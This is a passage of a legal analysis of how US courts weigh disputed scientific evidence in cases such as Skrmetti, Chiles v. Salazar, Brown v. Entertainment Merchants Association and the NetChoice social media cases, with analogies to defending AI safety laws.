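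The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Roberts, writing for the majority, held that it drew lines by age and medical use, not sex, so rational basis review applied. He quoted *Gonzales* on the discretion of legislatures. Tennessee had found that the treatment carried risks, including sterility, that its full effects were probably not yet known, and that the evidence for it was poor. Roberts wrote that the ban "responds directly to that uncertainty". On this reasoning, the state did not have to show that the pessimistic doctors were right, because the lack of good long-term studies was itself a reason to act.

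Roberts cited health authorities in Finland, England, Sweden and Norway, which had called the evidence insufficient or unreliable. He also cited a review for England's National Health Service that described the evidence on puberty blockers as "remarkably weak". The review came out in 2024, a year after Tennessee acted, but the Court accepted newer evidence here as it had in *Turner*. Roberts said he was using the foreign material only to show that basic factual questions remained open. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Norway, Sweden and England had not banned the treatment in every case. That is a good argument against treating the reviews as support for a complete ban, but it does not rebut Roberts's narrower point that the evidence was uncertain.

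Sotomayor's main objection was that the law classified patients by sex, so Tennessee should have had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. She recalled that Virginia, defending its ban on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), had warned the justices of a "bog of conflicting scientific opinion" and asked them to leave the matter to the legislature, which the Court refused to do. Her example shows how easily a state can produce scientific doubt when it wants deference, and why courts examine the evidence more closely when a law threatens a protected group or right. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that stricter scrutiny applied but would not predict the outcome, because the evidence was "extensive, complex, and disputed".

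Justice Clarence Thomas went further than the majority. In a concurring opinion, he argued that courts should not defer to expert consensus in such cases, that no consensus existed here, and that the Court's past deference to experts had led it to approve forced sterilization in 1927. On his view, Tennessee could have acted even if the medical profession had unanimously disagreed. That reasoning would protect a legislature that regulates AI when most researchers see no danger, as well as one that ignores researchers' warnings.

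### Chiles: consensus is not enough to restrict a viewpoint

Nine months later the Court considered a case in which the medical associations sided with the state. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy, challenged a 2019 law that forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado cited evidence linking such efforts, known as conversion therapy, to depression and suicide attempts. Twenty-five other states had similar laws. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under rational basis review.

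On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to a counselor who only talks, regulates speech and discriminates by viewpoint, because a counselor may support a client's gender transition but may not help a client who wants to avoid one. Such a restriction requires stricter review than rational basis or intermediate scrutiny. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, though SCOTUSblog reported that it had strongly hinted the ban would fail.

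Gorsuch argued that agreement among professionals cannot set the limits of what a professional may say, though he did not argue that conversion therapy works. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and on Colorado's reasoning a state could then have punished counselors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. He wrote, "Medical consensus, too, is not static; it evolves and always has." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that states must be able to enforce standards of care even when treatment consists of words, and that the profession had found this treatment ineffective and harmful.

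A broad professional consensus could not justify rational basis review for Colorado's law, so a divided body of AI researchers could not justify it for a similar law about AI. A law forbidding developers to tell customers that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated would restrict a viewpoint, and courts would probably strike it down even if every AI researcher supported it. California's SB 53 is much safer from such a challenge because it mainly requires disclosure, and Gorsuch left in place the *Zauderer* test for required disclosures.

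Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, added the qualification that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints might sometimes deserve less than the strictest review, if it raised no real concern that the government was suppressing ideas. She was discussing health care, but the point could matter for rules on what models may output. A rule against giving users instructions for a nerve agent would also depend on content without taking sides in any debate. Only two justices signed her opinion, so a state could not count on it.

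### Does the standard of review explain the results?

| Case | Standard | Medical opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobson* (1905) | Deferential, before the modern categories | Mostly for vaccination, with some dissent | Law upheld |
| *Stenberg* (2000) | Undue burden | Divided on whether the ban endangered women | Law struck down |
| *Gonzales* (2007) | Undue burden | Divided on the same question | Law upheld |
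| *Whole Woman's Health* (2016) | Undue burden, with benefits weighed against burdens | Strongly against the claimed benefits | Law struck down |
| *Skrmetti* (2025) | Rational basis | Major American associations against the law; several European reviews doubtful of the treatment | Law upheld |
| *Chiles* (2026) | Stricter than intermediate scrutiny | Strongly for the law | Sent back, and likely to fail |

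The standard of review explains the two most recent cases well. In *Skrmetti*, the trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny to Tennessee's law and blocked it, while the appeals court applied rational basis review and allowed it. The standard also explains how the medical associations could lose when they opposed a law on treatment and again later when they supported a law on speech.

Some critics offer a simpler explanation, that the justices' preferred outcomes decided the cases. An essay from the Oxford Human Rights Hub, *Chiles v. Salazar*, argues that the Court treated medical consensus unequally in *Skrmetti* and *Chiles*, which would suggest as much. The votes in *Chiles* are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Kagan and Sotomayor dissented in *Skrmetti* but joined Gorsuch in *Chiles*, and Kagan wrote that a law forbidding counselors to affirm a client's identity would face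 the same objection. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* treats the lopsided vote as a sign of growing skepticism about restrictions on contrarian speech. The critics' explanation is more plausible for *Skrmetti*, where the justices disagreed about whether the law classified by sex, and the answer largely settled the case.

*Stenberg* and *Gonzales* reached different results even though both applied the undue burden test to a ban on the same procedure, on similar medical evidence, so the standard of review does not explain the difference. McGinnis, in *Judging facts like law*, reports that Kennedy treated Congress's findings as one of two key differences between the cases. But Kennedy declined to give those findings decisive weight and said that one of the most important was false, so they can hardly explain the result. The other difference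 was that the federal act defined the banned procedure more precisely, which does not bear on whether women needed a health exception.

A change of judges probably explains much of the difference between *Stenberg* and *Gonzales*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority in *Stenberg*, and her replacement, Alito, voted to uphold the federal ban in *Gonzales*. Yet Kennedy wrote *Gonzales* and also joined the majority against the Texas law in *Whole Woman's Health*. The size of the burden may have distinguished those two laws, since the federal ban left doctors a safe alternative and the Texas law closed about half the state's clinics.

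*Stenberg* and *Gonzales* applied nominally the same test but assigned the risk of uncertainty to different parties. Breyer counted the possibility that the ban was dangerous against the state, while Kennedy ruled against the challengers because they had not proved that it was. Intermediate scrutiny could prove equally flexible in an AI case, so a developer who knows only that it applies does not yet know who will lose if the researchers are evenly divided.

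### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Ziegler (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Uncertainty*, proposes sorting the abortion cases by the kind of question that was uncertain. She calls uncertainty objective if research could in theory resolve it, and subjective if the question is moral or philosophical, such as the value of fetal life. She thinks courts should generally defer to legislatures on moral questions, while balancing the legislatures' views against constitutional rights, and should look for evidence on factual ones.

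Her distinction fits *Whole Woman's Health*, where the Court demanded evidence on a factual question and found almost none, but not *Gonzales*, where the Court deferred on the safety of a surgical method, which is also a factual question. Ziegler explains this by arguing that the Court has confused the two kinds of uncertainty and let moral disapproval influence how it resolves disputes about facts. The *Gonzales* opinion gives her some support, since Kennedy wrote at length about respect for human life and about women who regret abortions, although he admitted he had found "no reliable data" on such regret. But the Court also deferred on factual questions in *Jacobson* and *Skrmetti*, so her distinction works better as the reform she intends than as a description of the Court's decisions.

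The distinction between facts and values is still useful for reading expert declarations about AI, which often mix the two. Researchers can test the factual question of whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. How much risk of disaster a society should accept in return for faster medical progress is a moral question. Computer scientists have no special authority on it, and legislatures have a good claim to deference.

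The probability of human extinction is a question of fact, but no study can settle it in advance. A court that followed Ziegler might demand evidence that no state could supply, however good its reasons for concern. The state could still defend how much of this risk it will tolerate as a choice about values.

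## Psychological studies: the violent video game case

In *Turner*, *Gonzales* and *Skrmetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld laws despite divided evidence, but in each case it applied something less than strict scrutiny. California wanted similar deference for a law that restricted video games because of their content. The Court refused in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), explaining that competing studies do little to help a state defend a law under strict scrutiny.

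### California's law and its concession

In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the package. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being" and that met three conditions adapted from the legal definition of obscenity. Violators could be fined up to $1,000. Parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles could still buy the games for a child. Industry groups sued before the law took effect, and the courts never allowed California to enforce it.

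The bill's sponsor, Leland Yee, a legislator with a doctorate in child psychology, said that "study upon study" showed the games harmed children. The state's lawyers, however, acknowledged that they could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Ford (2013), in *The Law and Science of Video Game Violence*, blames the state's own briefs for much of the damage from this concession. The lawyers repeatedly said they should not have to prove a "direct causal link", and wrote that the legislature's studies established a "correlation". They also explained, correctly in Ford's view, that scientists infer causes by combining experiments, surveys and long-term studies, but they had already conceded so much that the explanation carried little weight.

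In the federal appeals court, California's lawyer disclaimed any interest in stopping players from behaving aggressively toward others and relied instead on psychological and neurological harm to the players themselves. The judges then set aside some of the research as irrelevant because it was about aggression.

### Why Turner did not help

California argued that it did not need proof of causation, because *Turner* allowed a legislature to predict a causal link from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, answered that *Turner* involved a content-neutral law, while California had singled out games for what they depicted. He concluded that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state, having regulated content, bore the risk of uncertainty.

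Scalia did not say how much proof would have been enough. He wrote that California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. In a footnote he referred to "the degree of certitude that strict scrutiny requires" but did not define it.

### Scalia's reading of Anderson's research

California relied mainly on the work of Craig Anderson, a psychologist at Iowa State University. Scalia observed that every court to consider this research had rejected it. Quoting the appeals court, he wrote that nearly all of it was based on correlation and that most of the studies had "significant, admitted flaws in methodology". At best, he wrote, they connected violent games with "minuscule real-world effects", such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more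 likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", an effect that Scalia thought the state had no compelling interest in preventing.

Justice Antonin Scalia was right that the laboratory results are a long way from violence, but wrong to treat the research as almost entirely correlational. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent cites experiments that randomly assigned people to a violent or a nonviolent game, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the game caused it. Their weakness is that they measure substitutes for aggression, such as word completion or blasts of noise. Ford argues that the majority in effect recognized only experiments that measured the real harm directly, which is a much narrower idea of causal evidence than scientists use.

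At least one experiment came close to that ideal. In 1995 two researchers had 60 boys aged seven and eight play either a fighting game or a motorcycle game, then filmed them at play and recorded acts of physical and verbal aggression. Breyer counted the study as evidence of harm. California's brief did not discuss it. Ford thinks the fighting game was almost certainly too mild for the law to cover, so the study would have been of limited help to the state.

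Evidence about AI often relies on proxies too. A model's score on written virology questions doesn't directly measure whether it could help someone carry out an attack with a virus, and a developer's lawyer could mock the score as easily as Scalia mocked the word test. A state would have stronger evidence from an experiment in which amateurs attempt real laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, though even those tasks would fall well short of building a weapon.

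In his most effective argument, Scalia accepted Anderson's findings. Testifying in an earlier case, Anderson had said that violent games had about the same effect as violence on television. He also said researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game rated suitable for everyone, and even from a picture of a gun. If that was true, California had no good reason to restrict one source of the harm and ignore the others. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and said this alone was enough to defeat it.

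Ford thinks this argument alone justified the result. He adds that Anderson agreed, under cross-examination in an Illinois case, that no research supported treating games with humanlike victims differently from games with alien ones. California's lawyer conceded to the justices that the law would not cover violence against Vulcans, the humanlike aliens in *Star Trek*.

A developer facing a restriction on what its model may output could similarly argue that textbooks and search engines already provide the same help. The state would need evidence that the model provides help they don't. A developer might also ask why a law applies only to companies above a certain revenue if a smaller company's model is equally capable. The state could reply that the largest companies usually reach dangerous capabilities first. That answer is reasonable under intermediate scrutiny but might not be precise enough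 under strict scrutiny.

The industry's voluntary rating system also counted against California. In 2004, 69 percent of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 were able to buy games rated for players 17 and over, but by 2009 only about 20 percent of those under 17 could. Scalia wrote that the state had no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of further progress. Justice Samuel Alito replied that the industry had adopted its ratings because it feared federal regulation, and that the ruling largely removed that threat. AI companies also have voluntary safety frameworks, so a court may have to decide how far to rely on commitments that a company can withdraw.

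### Breyer's reading of the same studies

Breyer also applied strict scrutiny, though he said he would not do so "mechanically". He would have upheld the law. He considered the burden modest because a child could still get any game with a parent's help. As evidence of harm, he cited long-term studies of young people in Germany, Japan and the United States, laboratory experiments, surveys of schoolchildren, brain imaging, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

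Justice Breyer acknowledged that experts disputed the studies' conclusions and that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say who was right, so he relied on professional associations that had reviewed the research. Six of them, including the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association, had declared in 2000 that over 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. They had less evidence on video games then, but later statements by the American Psychological Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics dealt with games specifically. Breyer thought that the studies and these opinions together gave the Court enough reason to defer to the legislature.

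Scalia answered that a judge who could not say whether the studies were right could hardly find that California had met its burden. That is hard to rebut if strict scrutiny makes the state bear the uncertainty. Breyer's best response was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court deferred to the government's national security judgments while applying strict scrutiny to a ban on helping terrorist groups. Scalia did not discuss it. The federal government could cite *Holder* to defend an AI law directed at foreign adversaries or terrorists, but a state would find it less useful.

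With help from the Court's library, Breyer also attached two lists of journal articles. By Ford's count, 115 articles supported the claim of harm and 34 did not. The articles are far from independent, so this ratio of more than three to one is weaker evidence of a clear majority than it seems. Anderson wrote or co-wrote 21 of the 115, and his critic Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 34. Three articles on the longer list and one on the shorter came from a single exchange in 2010 about one of Anderson's meta-analyses. Ferguson also argued in one of the listed articles that journals had favored studies that found an effect. If he was right, the longer list was partly a product of that preference.

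Deferring to the legislature would make more sense if legislators had studied the evidence carefully. Ford watched recordings of two California committee hearings on the bill and its predecessor, and found little sign that they had. In 2004 the committee watched about a minute of game footage and gave four witnesses five minutes each. In 2005 each side had 15 minutes, and the best overview of the research probably came from a program director for the Girl Scouts. No researcher who believed that violent media caused harm testified at either hearing. Yee wrongly implied in 2004 that nobody had run experiments on violent games and aggression.

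Ford points out that nobody has compared how well judges and legislators evaluate science, so these hearings do not prove that judges do it better. But they weaken Breyer's case for deference, which assumed that the legislature had some advantage. A state that expects a challenge to its AI law could avoid this criticism with fairly little effort by hearing from leading researchers on both sides and giving them enough time to explain their disagreement.

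### Alito's caution about new technology

Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because he found its definition of a violent game too vague. He disliked the majority's confidence and thought judges should not assume a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one, or hastily dismiss legislators who may be better placed to understand its effects. He considered games "likely to be available in the near future" as well as those on sale, including games that would let players physically feel what happened to their characters. In a passage that Gillman and colleagues reprint, he wrote that the Court "acts prematurely" in dismissing the possibility that games affect some minors differently from books or films.

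He also feared that the ruling would require evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". Scalia replied that the studies did concern the new technology and still failed to prove the harm. He added that if Alito was not sure whether games differed from other media, the state had not satisfied strict scrutiny.

Alito's opinion is the most useful part of *Brown* for a state defending an AI law, since AI changes faster than video games did and some of its predicted effects cannot yet be observed. But only two justices signed it, and Alito did not say that he would have upheld a better-drafted law. His vote also suggests that a law restricting AI outputs in vague terms could lose even before judges who take the danger seriously.

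### Comparing the scientists' credentials

Each side also had a supporting brief from scientists. The brief for California included a statement by 13 researchers, endorsed by 102 more, that violent games make aggressive behavior more likely. In the industry's brief, 82 signers called the state's research "profoundly flawed". Before the ruling, *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* (Sacks, Bushman and Anderson, 2011) compared the two groups' publications to help the justices decide whom to believe.

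They searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature with more than three million entries, for each person's name with words such as "violence" and "aggression", and read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. They also ran a narrower search for original research on whether violent media affect aggression, and counted articles in "top-tier" journals separately, defining "top-tier" by how often a journal is cited.

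| Publications | 13 authors of the statement for California | All 115 signers for California | 82 signers for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles on violence or aggression, average per person | 22.31 | 10.53 | 1.21 |
| People with at least one such article | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| Original articles on the effects of violent media, average per person | 4.54 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Such articles in top-tier journals, average per person | 3.38 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
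| People with at least one article on media violence | 100% | 37% | 13% |

Sacks and colleagues concluded that California's experts were far better qualified and that the Court should reject the industry's brief. The difference is large on every measure, but their most striking figure is misleading. They reported that the 13 authors on California's side had published over 338 times as many top-tier articles per person as the industry's signers. This is 3.38 divided by 0.01, and the 0.01 is a rounded average for 82 signers who had published one article between them. Without the rounding, the ratio is about 277, and one more article by any signer would have halved it.

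The table also supports California less strongly than the authors suggest. Of the 115 signers on California's side, 63 percent had published no peer-reviewed article on media violence. Most signers on both sides were therefore endorsing other researchers' conclusions.

Two of the three authors were parties to the dispute they were judging. Anderson had helped write the statement for California, and the state's case depended mainly on his research. Bushman had published with him for years, and in 2010 they had jointly defended Anderson's work against Ferguson. They named Anderson as a coauthor of the statement and disclosed in a footnote that they disagreed with much of the industry's brief. They urged the justices to consider the financial interests of the industry's supporters, but did not present their own stake as a reason for caution. Anyone can repeat a database search, so the conflict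 does not make the figures wrong. The conflict matters more for the choices behind the figures, especially the decision to measure expertise by publications on violence and aggression.

The critics' best reply was in the brief they had already filed, which addressed the research rather than credentials. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell (2012) summarize its main points in *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*. One of Anderson's own meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.152 between violent games and aggression, which corresponds to only 2.31 percent of the variation in aggression. The critics thought even this might be too high, because the analysis had not properly controlled for other causes. They also objected that experimenters used measures of aggression such as a person's willingness to blast noise at a nonexistent opponent, and that the few long-term studies had measured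 children only twice, over short periods.

Comparing credentials does not answer these objections, because their soundness does not depend on who makes them. A statistician who had never written about aggression could make them well. Small correlations can still matter when millions of children play, so the critics' figure does not show that the games are harmless, but it does make it harder to call the effect compelling.

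None of the opinions in *Brown* relied on the comparison of experts. Scalia asked what the studies proved, and neither the number of scientists on each side nor their publication records affected his answer. Breyer gave weight to expert opinion but took it from professional associations. Counting and ranking experts may therefore help a state under a lenient standard by showing that its view is respectable, but it is a poor substitute for strong evidence under strict scrutiny.

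Ranking AI researchers would also create a selection problem. People who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to spend a career publishing on it, so a search for articles on AI catastrophe would probably favor researchers who worry about it. A search for articles on machine learning in general would produce a different ranking, and neither ranking would show who best predicts what AI will do. The same experts can also reappear when the subject changes. Ferguson (2026), for example, has since given a declaration in a suit over a California law on minors online.

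### Objections to the standard of proof

Calvert and colleagues think the majority in *Brown* may have demanded more than social science can provide. So many things influence a child's behavior that researchers cannot completely isolate any one of them, and an ethics board would probably not let them expose children to material they believed harmful. Scientists therefore usually judge causes by the weight of the evidence, which is close to what Scalia rejected. Calvert and colleagues also object that he required the effects of games to be larger than those of other media without saying how much larger.

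They also accuse Scalia of inconsistency. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), on swearing in broadcasts, he wrote that nobody could demand a multiyear controlled study in which some children hear indecent broadcasts and others do not. He accepted the common-sense point that children copy what they hear. The contrast is real but weaker than it looks. The Court in *Fox* decided only whether a federal agency had acted reasonably under administrative law and left the First Amendment question open, and this difference in legal standard explains much of the difference in the proof required.

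Calvert and colleagues propose a sliding scale under which courts would require less proof of causation when experiments are difficult, and perhaps stronger evidence of correlation to compensate. They adapt it from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), where the Court said that the evidence a government needs depends on how novel and plausible its justification is. Their version would help a state defend an AI law aimed at a disaster that nobody can ethically stage. But it could also favor laws based on untestable fears, and there may be no correlations to compensate for the missing experiments. The Court's original version is less favorable to AI laws because it requires more evidence for a novel justification.

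They also suggest that social scientists file briefs that support neither side and explain what research on a question can and cannot establish. Such briefs would suit AI cases, where a judge may need to know why nobody can measure the probability of extinction before deciding how much the missing measurement should count against the state. Legislators have a financial reason to want this advice before they pass a law. After losing *Brown*, California agreed to pay the industry $950,000 for its legal costs.

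Ford agrees with the result in *Brown* but thinks the courts in the video game cases did a mediocre job with the science. He makes an exception for Matthew Kennelly, a federal judge in Illinois who held a trial on a similar law. While hearing Anderson testify, Kennelly remarked that training for new judges should include a statistics course. He also ruled against the state, but he thought many of the laboratory measures of aggression were probably valid, and he criticized the Illinois legislature for failing to consider evidence against its view. Ford suggests that judges understand science better when they rely less on lawyers to explain it. That would give a judge in an AI case a reason to question the opposing researchers in person before ruling on a preliminary injunction.

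## Studies of social media and minors: the NetChoice cases

*Brown* left open how much research a state needs before it can protect minors from a newer technology, and judges have since faced that question in cases about social media. More than a dozen states have passed laws to protect minors on social media. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, has challenged the laws under the First Amendment. Trial judges blocked most of them, sometimes because the state had not proved that social media harms children. In 2026 federal appeals courts ruled for Ohio, Florida and Georgia, but largely for reasons other than the strength of the research.

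### What the researchers dispute

In May 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, issued an advisory warning of "ample indicators" that social media can seriously harm young people's mental health. Judge Alice Batchelder reviewed his main evidence in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a decision on Ohio's law by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. One study followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, adjusted for their mental health at the start. Another treated Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges as a natural experiment and linked its arrival to a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety. In a randomized trial, people who gave up a social media platform for four weeks reported greater well-being. Murthy acknowledged that most earlier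 research was correlational, focused on adults and young adults, and produced a range of results.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, reviewed the research the same year. They found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population as a whole.

The two reports contradict each other less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. Murthy found that nobody had shown social media to be safe enough for children, which in effect put the burden of proof on the companies. The National Academies found that nobody had shown that it caused harm across the population, in effect putting the burden on those who allege harm. Judges make a similar choice about the burden of proof when they select a standard of review.

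Individual researchers disagree more. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, has made a similar case. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a review of Haidt's book that researchers had searched for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones, and that unhappy teenagers may simply use social media more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents to calculate that digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and Twenge objected that this figure combines social media with television and other screens, and that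 the association is stronger for girls who use social media.

Experiments have not ended the dispute. Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who criticized the video game research in *Brown*, combined the existing experiments in 2024 and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Haidt answered that Ferguson had mixed very short trials with trials lasting weeks, and that the longer ones showed a benefit from giving up social media. In a much larger experiment, published in 2025, researchers paid some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivating improved users' emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, both very small gains.

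The four-week trial that Murthy cited found an improvement of about 0.09 of a standard deviation. His advisory described it as 25 to 40 percent of the effect of treatments such as self-help therapy, which makes the same result sound much larger. Both experiments also studied adults, and neither could show what would happen if a whole class of 13-year-olds left social media together. The Facebook study comes closer because entire colleges gained access at once, but it covers students in the mid-2000s, before most people had smartphones.

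### How trial judges treated the evidence

Not all the judges who ruled on these laws weighed the research, and some who accepted that social media is harmful still blocked the law before them.

| Ruling | Standard | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, trial court (2024) | Strict scrutiny | The state had not shown a clear causal link, and the law was poorly tailored |
| Arkansas, trial court (2025) | Strict scrutiny | Social media can harm minors, but the law restricted too much speech |
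| Ohio, trial court (2025) | Strict scrutiny | The research was mostly correlational, and the law was too blunt |
| Virginia, trial court (2026) | Strict scrutiny | The state had to use less restrictive alternatives |
| Ohio, appeals court (June 2026) | Strict scrutiny, for two of three judges | One judge found the evidence sufficient, and another found NetChoice's challenge incomplete |
| Texas, appeals court (July 2026) | None for the provisions it decided | Standing, federal preemption and a Supreme Court precedent |
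| Florida, appeals court (October 2026) | The more lenient review for content-neutral laws | The law did not depend on what platforms publish |
| Georgia, appeals court (October 2026) | None | NetChoice had not shown how far the law reached |

The Utah judge made the clearest demand for proof of causation. Utah relied on Surgeon General Murthy's advisory, which the judge found more cautious than the state's lawyers had suggested. Murthy had warned of a serious risk, but he had also written that nobody had yet done thorough independent studies of safety. The judge concluded that Utah had not established a clear causal relationship between minors' use of social media and poor mental health. Under *Brown*, the state bears the uncertainty, so the advisory alone could not support the law.

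In Ohio, Judge Algenon Marbley had somewhat more evidence. The state submitted the advisory, a study of how much the companies earn from advertising to minors, research on minors' well-being, and a statement from an investigator of online child exploitation. Marbley agreed with NetChoice that nearly all the research on harm was "based on correlation", a phrase from *Brown*. He also called the law a "breathtakingly blunt instrument", because it kept children off whole websites to protect them from parts of those sites. Both sides had agreed to rely on documents and called no expert witnesses, so no scientist explained to Marbley why some correlations are better evidence of a cause than others.

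The Arkansas litigation shows that better evidence of harm does not always help. In 2023 Judge Timothy Brooks applied intermediate scrutiny and provisionally blocked the state's parental consent law, partly because the state's data did not clearly connect the harms it described with the platforms the law covered. In 2025 he applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down because it restricted too much protected speech, even though he accepted that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors".

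Virginia limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), the trial judge applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based, exempting services that mainly carry news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. She wrote that the question was whether there were "less restrictive alternatives", not whether the law would work. A Louisiana judge also treated that state's law as content-based and blocked it in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Amy Totenberg, who blocked Georgia's law in June 2025, emphasized the burdens on speech, including the loss of anonymity for users who would have to prove their age.

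Several of these judges were willing to assume that social media harms minors, but asked why the state had not chosen a narrower rule. A state defending an AI law could therefore err by focusing only on proving that AI is dangerous.

### Ohio's law before three appeals judges

Ohio's 2023 law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on a social media site that targets children or that children are likely to use. Companies that violate it face fines that rise to $10,000 a day. On June 18, 2026, two of the three judges on a panel of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, rejected NetChoice's challenge for different reasons.

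Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, thought the law was content-based because it directed officials to consider a site's subject matter, its music and any celebrities who appeal to children, and because it exempted comment sections on news sites. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that Ohio had satisfied it. He acknowledged that much of the available evidence "establishes only correlation", but thought some experiments indicated that social media was a cause of psychological harm.

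Clay distinguished Ohio's case from *Brown*, which California had lost. He thought Ohio's evidence was stronger because it concerned depression and distorted body image, not small effects such as noisier play. He also reasoned that NetChoice had offered no evidence that other media harm minors in the way social media does, whereas California's own researcher had found the same effects from cartoons. Clay concluded that the link between social media and minors' well-being was "neither novel nor implausible", and that Ohio had therefore produced enough evidence.

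Clay is right that depression is a much more serious harm than noisy behavior in children. But his test for the evidence is easier to meet than the one in *Brown*. His test comes from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri*, a campaign finance case in which the Supreme Court did not apply strict scrutiny. He also counted the lack of evidence on other media against NetChoice, although under strict scrutiny the state has to prove its case. The most persuasive studies before him, the Facebook study and the randomized trial, were of college students and adults, not children under 16.

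Clay added that NetChoice's criticisms of the evidence could at most create a factual dispute. That would normally be a reason to send the case back for more evidence, as the justices did in the first *Turner* decision, but the Ohio court ordered judgment for the state.

Batchelder, the second vote for Ohio, examined the research in more detail but did not decide the case on it. She wrote that the evidence did not "universally" point to a causal relationship, and she quoted a study submitted by Ohio itself that found "considerable uncertainty about how social media use relates to well-being". The study suggested that the effects might vary with age and sex, and that moderate use could be better for some older children than none, with harm appearing only above a certain amount. In that case, an average over all children would show little effect even if heavy use were dangerous.

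She gave two reasons not to dismiss Ohio's evidence even though it fell short of proof. Social media companies hold much of the data researchers need, and Murthy had reported widespread concern among scientists that the companies would not share it. Ohio also had evidence that some platforms were designed to be addictive, including a former Facebook executive's testimony to Congress that the company had copied tobacco firms. NetChoice did not rebut this evidence. Batchelder voted for Ohio, however, because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge without first showing the full range of sites and activities the law would affect.

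Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied, and he did not doubt that social media can harm minors. But he objected that a parent would have to consent only once, after which the child could use the site unsupervised. He did not see how that would prevent lost sleep, bullying or addiction. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had treated the harm as a serious social problem and still rejected a law that let children have violent games only with a parent's permission. Ritz thought the same reasoning should apply. Clay had answered that a parent's involvement would itself reduce the harm, but he cited no study to support this prediction.

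To support an AI law, a state could quote Clay's view that Ohio's research satisfies strict scrutiny, but a developer could reply that no other judge on the panel adopted it.

Batchelder's point about the missing data may be more useful to a state. AI developers control most of the information about what their models can do and what went wrong in testing, so a judge might hesitate to let them benefit from gaps in the evidence that only they could fill. The argument is strongest for a law such as SB 53, which requires developers to disclose some of that information. It is weaker for a law based on forecasts of extinction, since no developer has data that would show whether those forecasts are right.

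### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and content-neutral laws

States hoping for an easier standard often cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a Supreme Court decision about pornography. According to the Western District of Texas, a federal trial court, the Texas law at issue required websites to check that visitors were at least 18 if more than a third of a site's content was "sexual material harmful to minors". An adult industry group argued that the law should face strict scrutiny because it also burdened adults, who have a right to see such material. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep them away from it, and that an age check burdens adults only incidentally.

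Earlier cases had already established the state's interest in keeping such material from children, so Texas did not need to win a dispute among psychologists. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), on the sale of sexual magazines to minors, the Supreme Court acknowledged that studies had neither proved nor disproved that the magazines were harmful. It upheld the law anyway because the legislature's belief that they were harmful was not irrational. The Court could accept this low standard because minors had no right to the magazines.

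Social media is different in that respect, since most of what children read and post there is protected speech. Josh Blackman, a law professor at South Texas College of Law, told The Washington Times (2025) that *Free Speech Coalition* was tied closely to pornography and did not really affect the challenge to Texas's social media law, which covers far more. The decision hurt Ohio's argument that its law should get rational basis review because it regulated contracts with children. Clay cited *Free Speech Coalition* for the rule that such lenient review is only for laws that do not affect fundamental rights at all.

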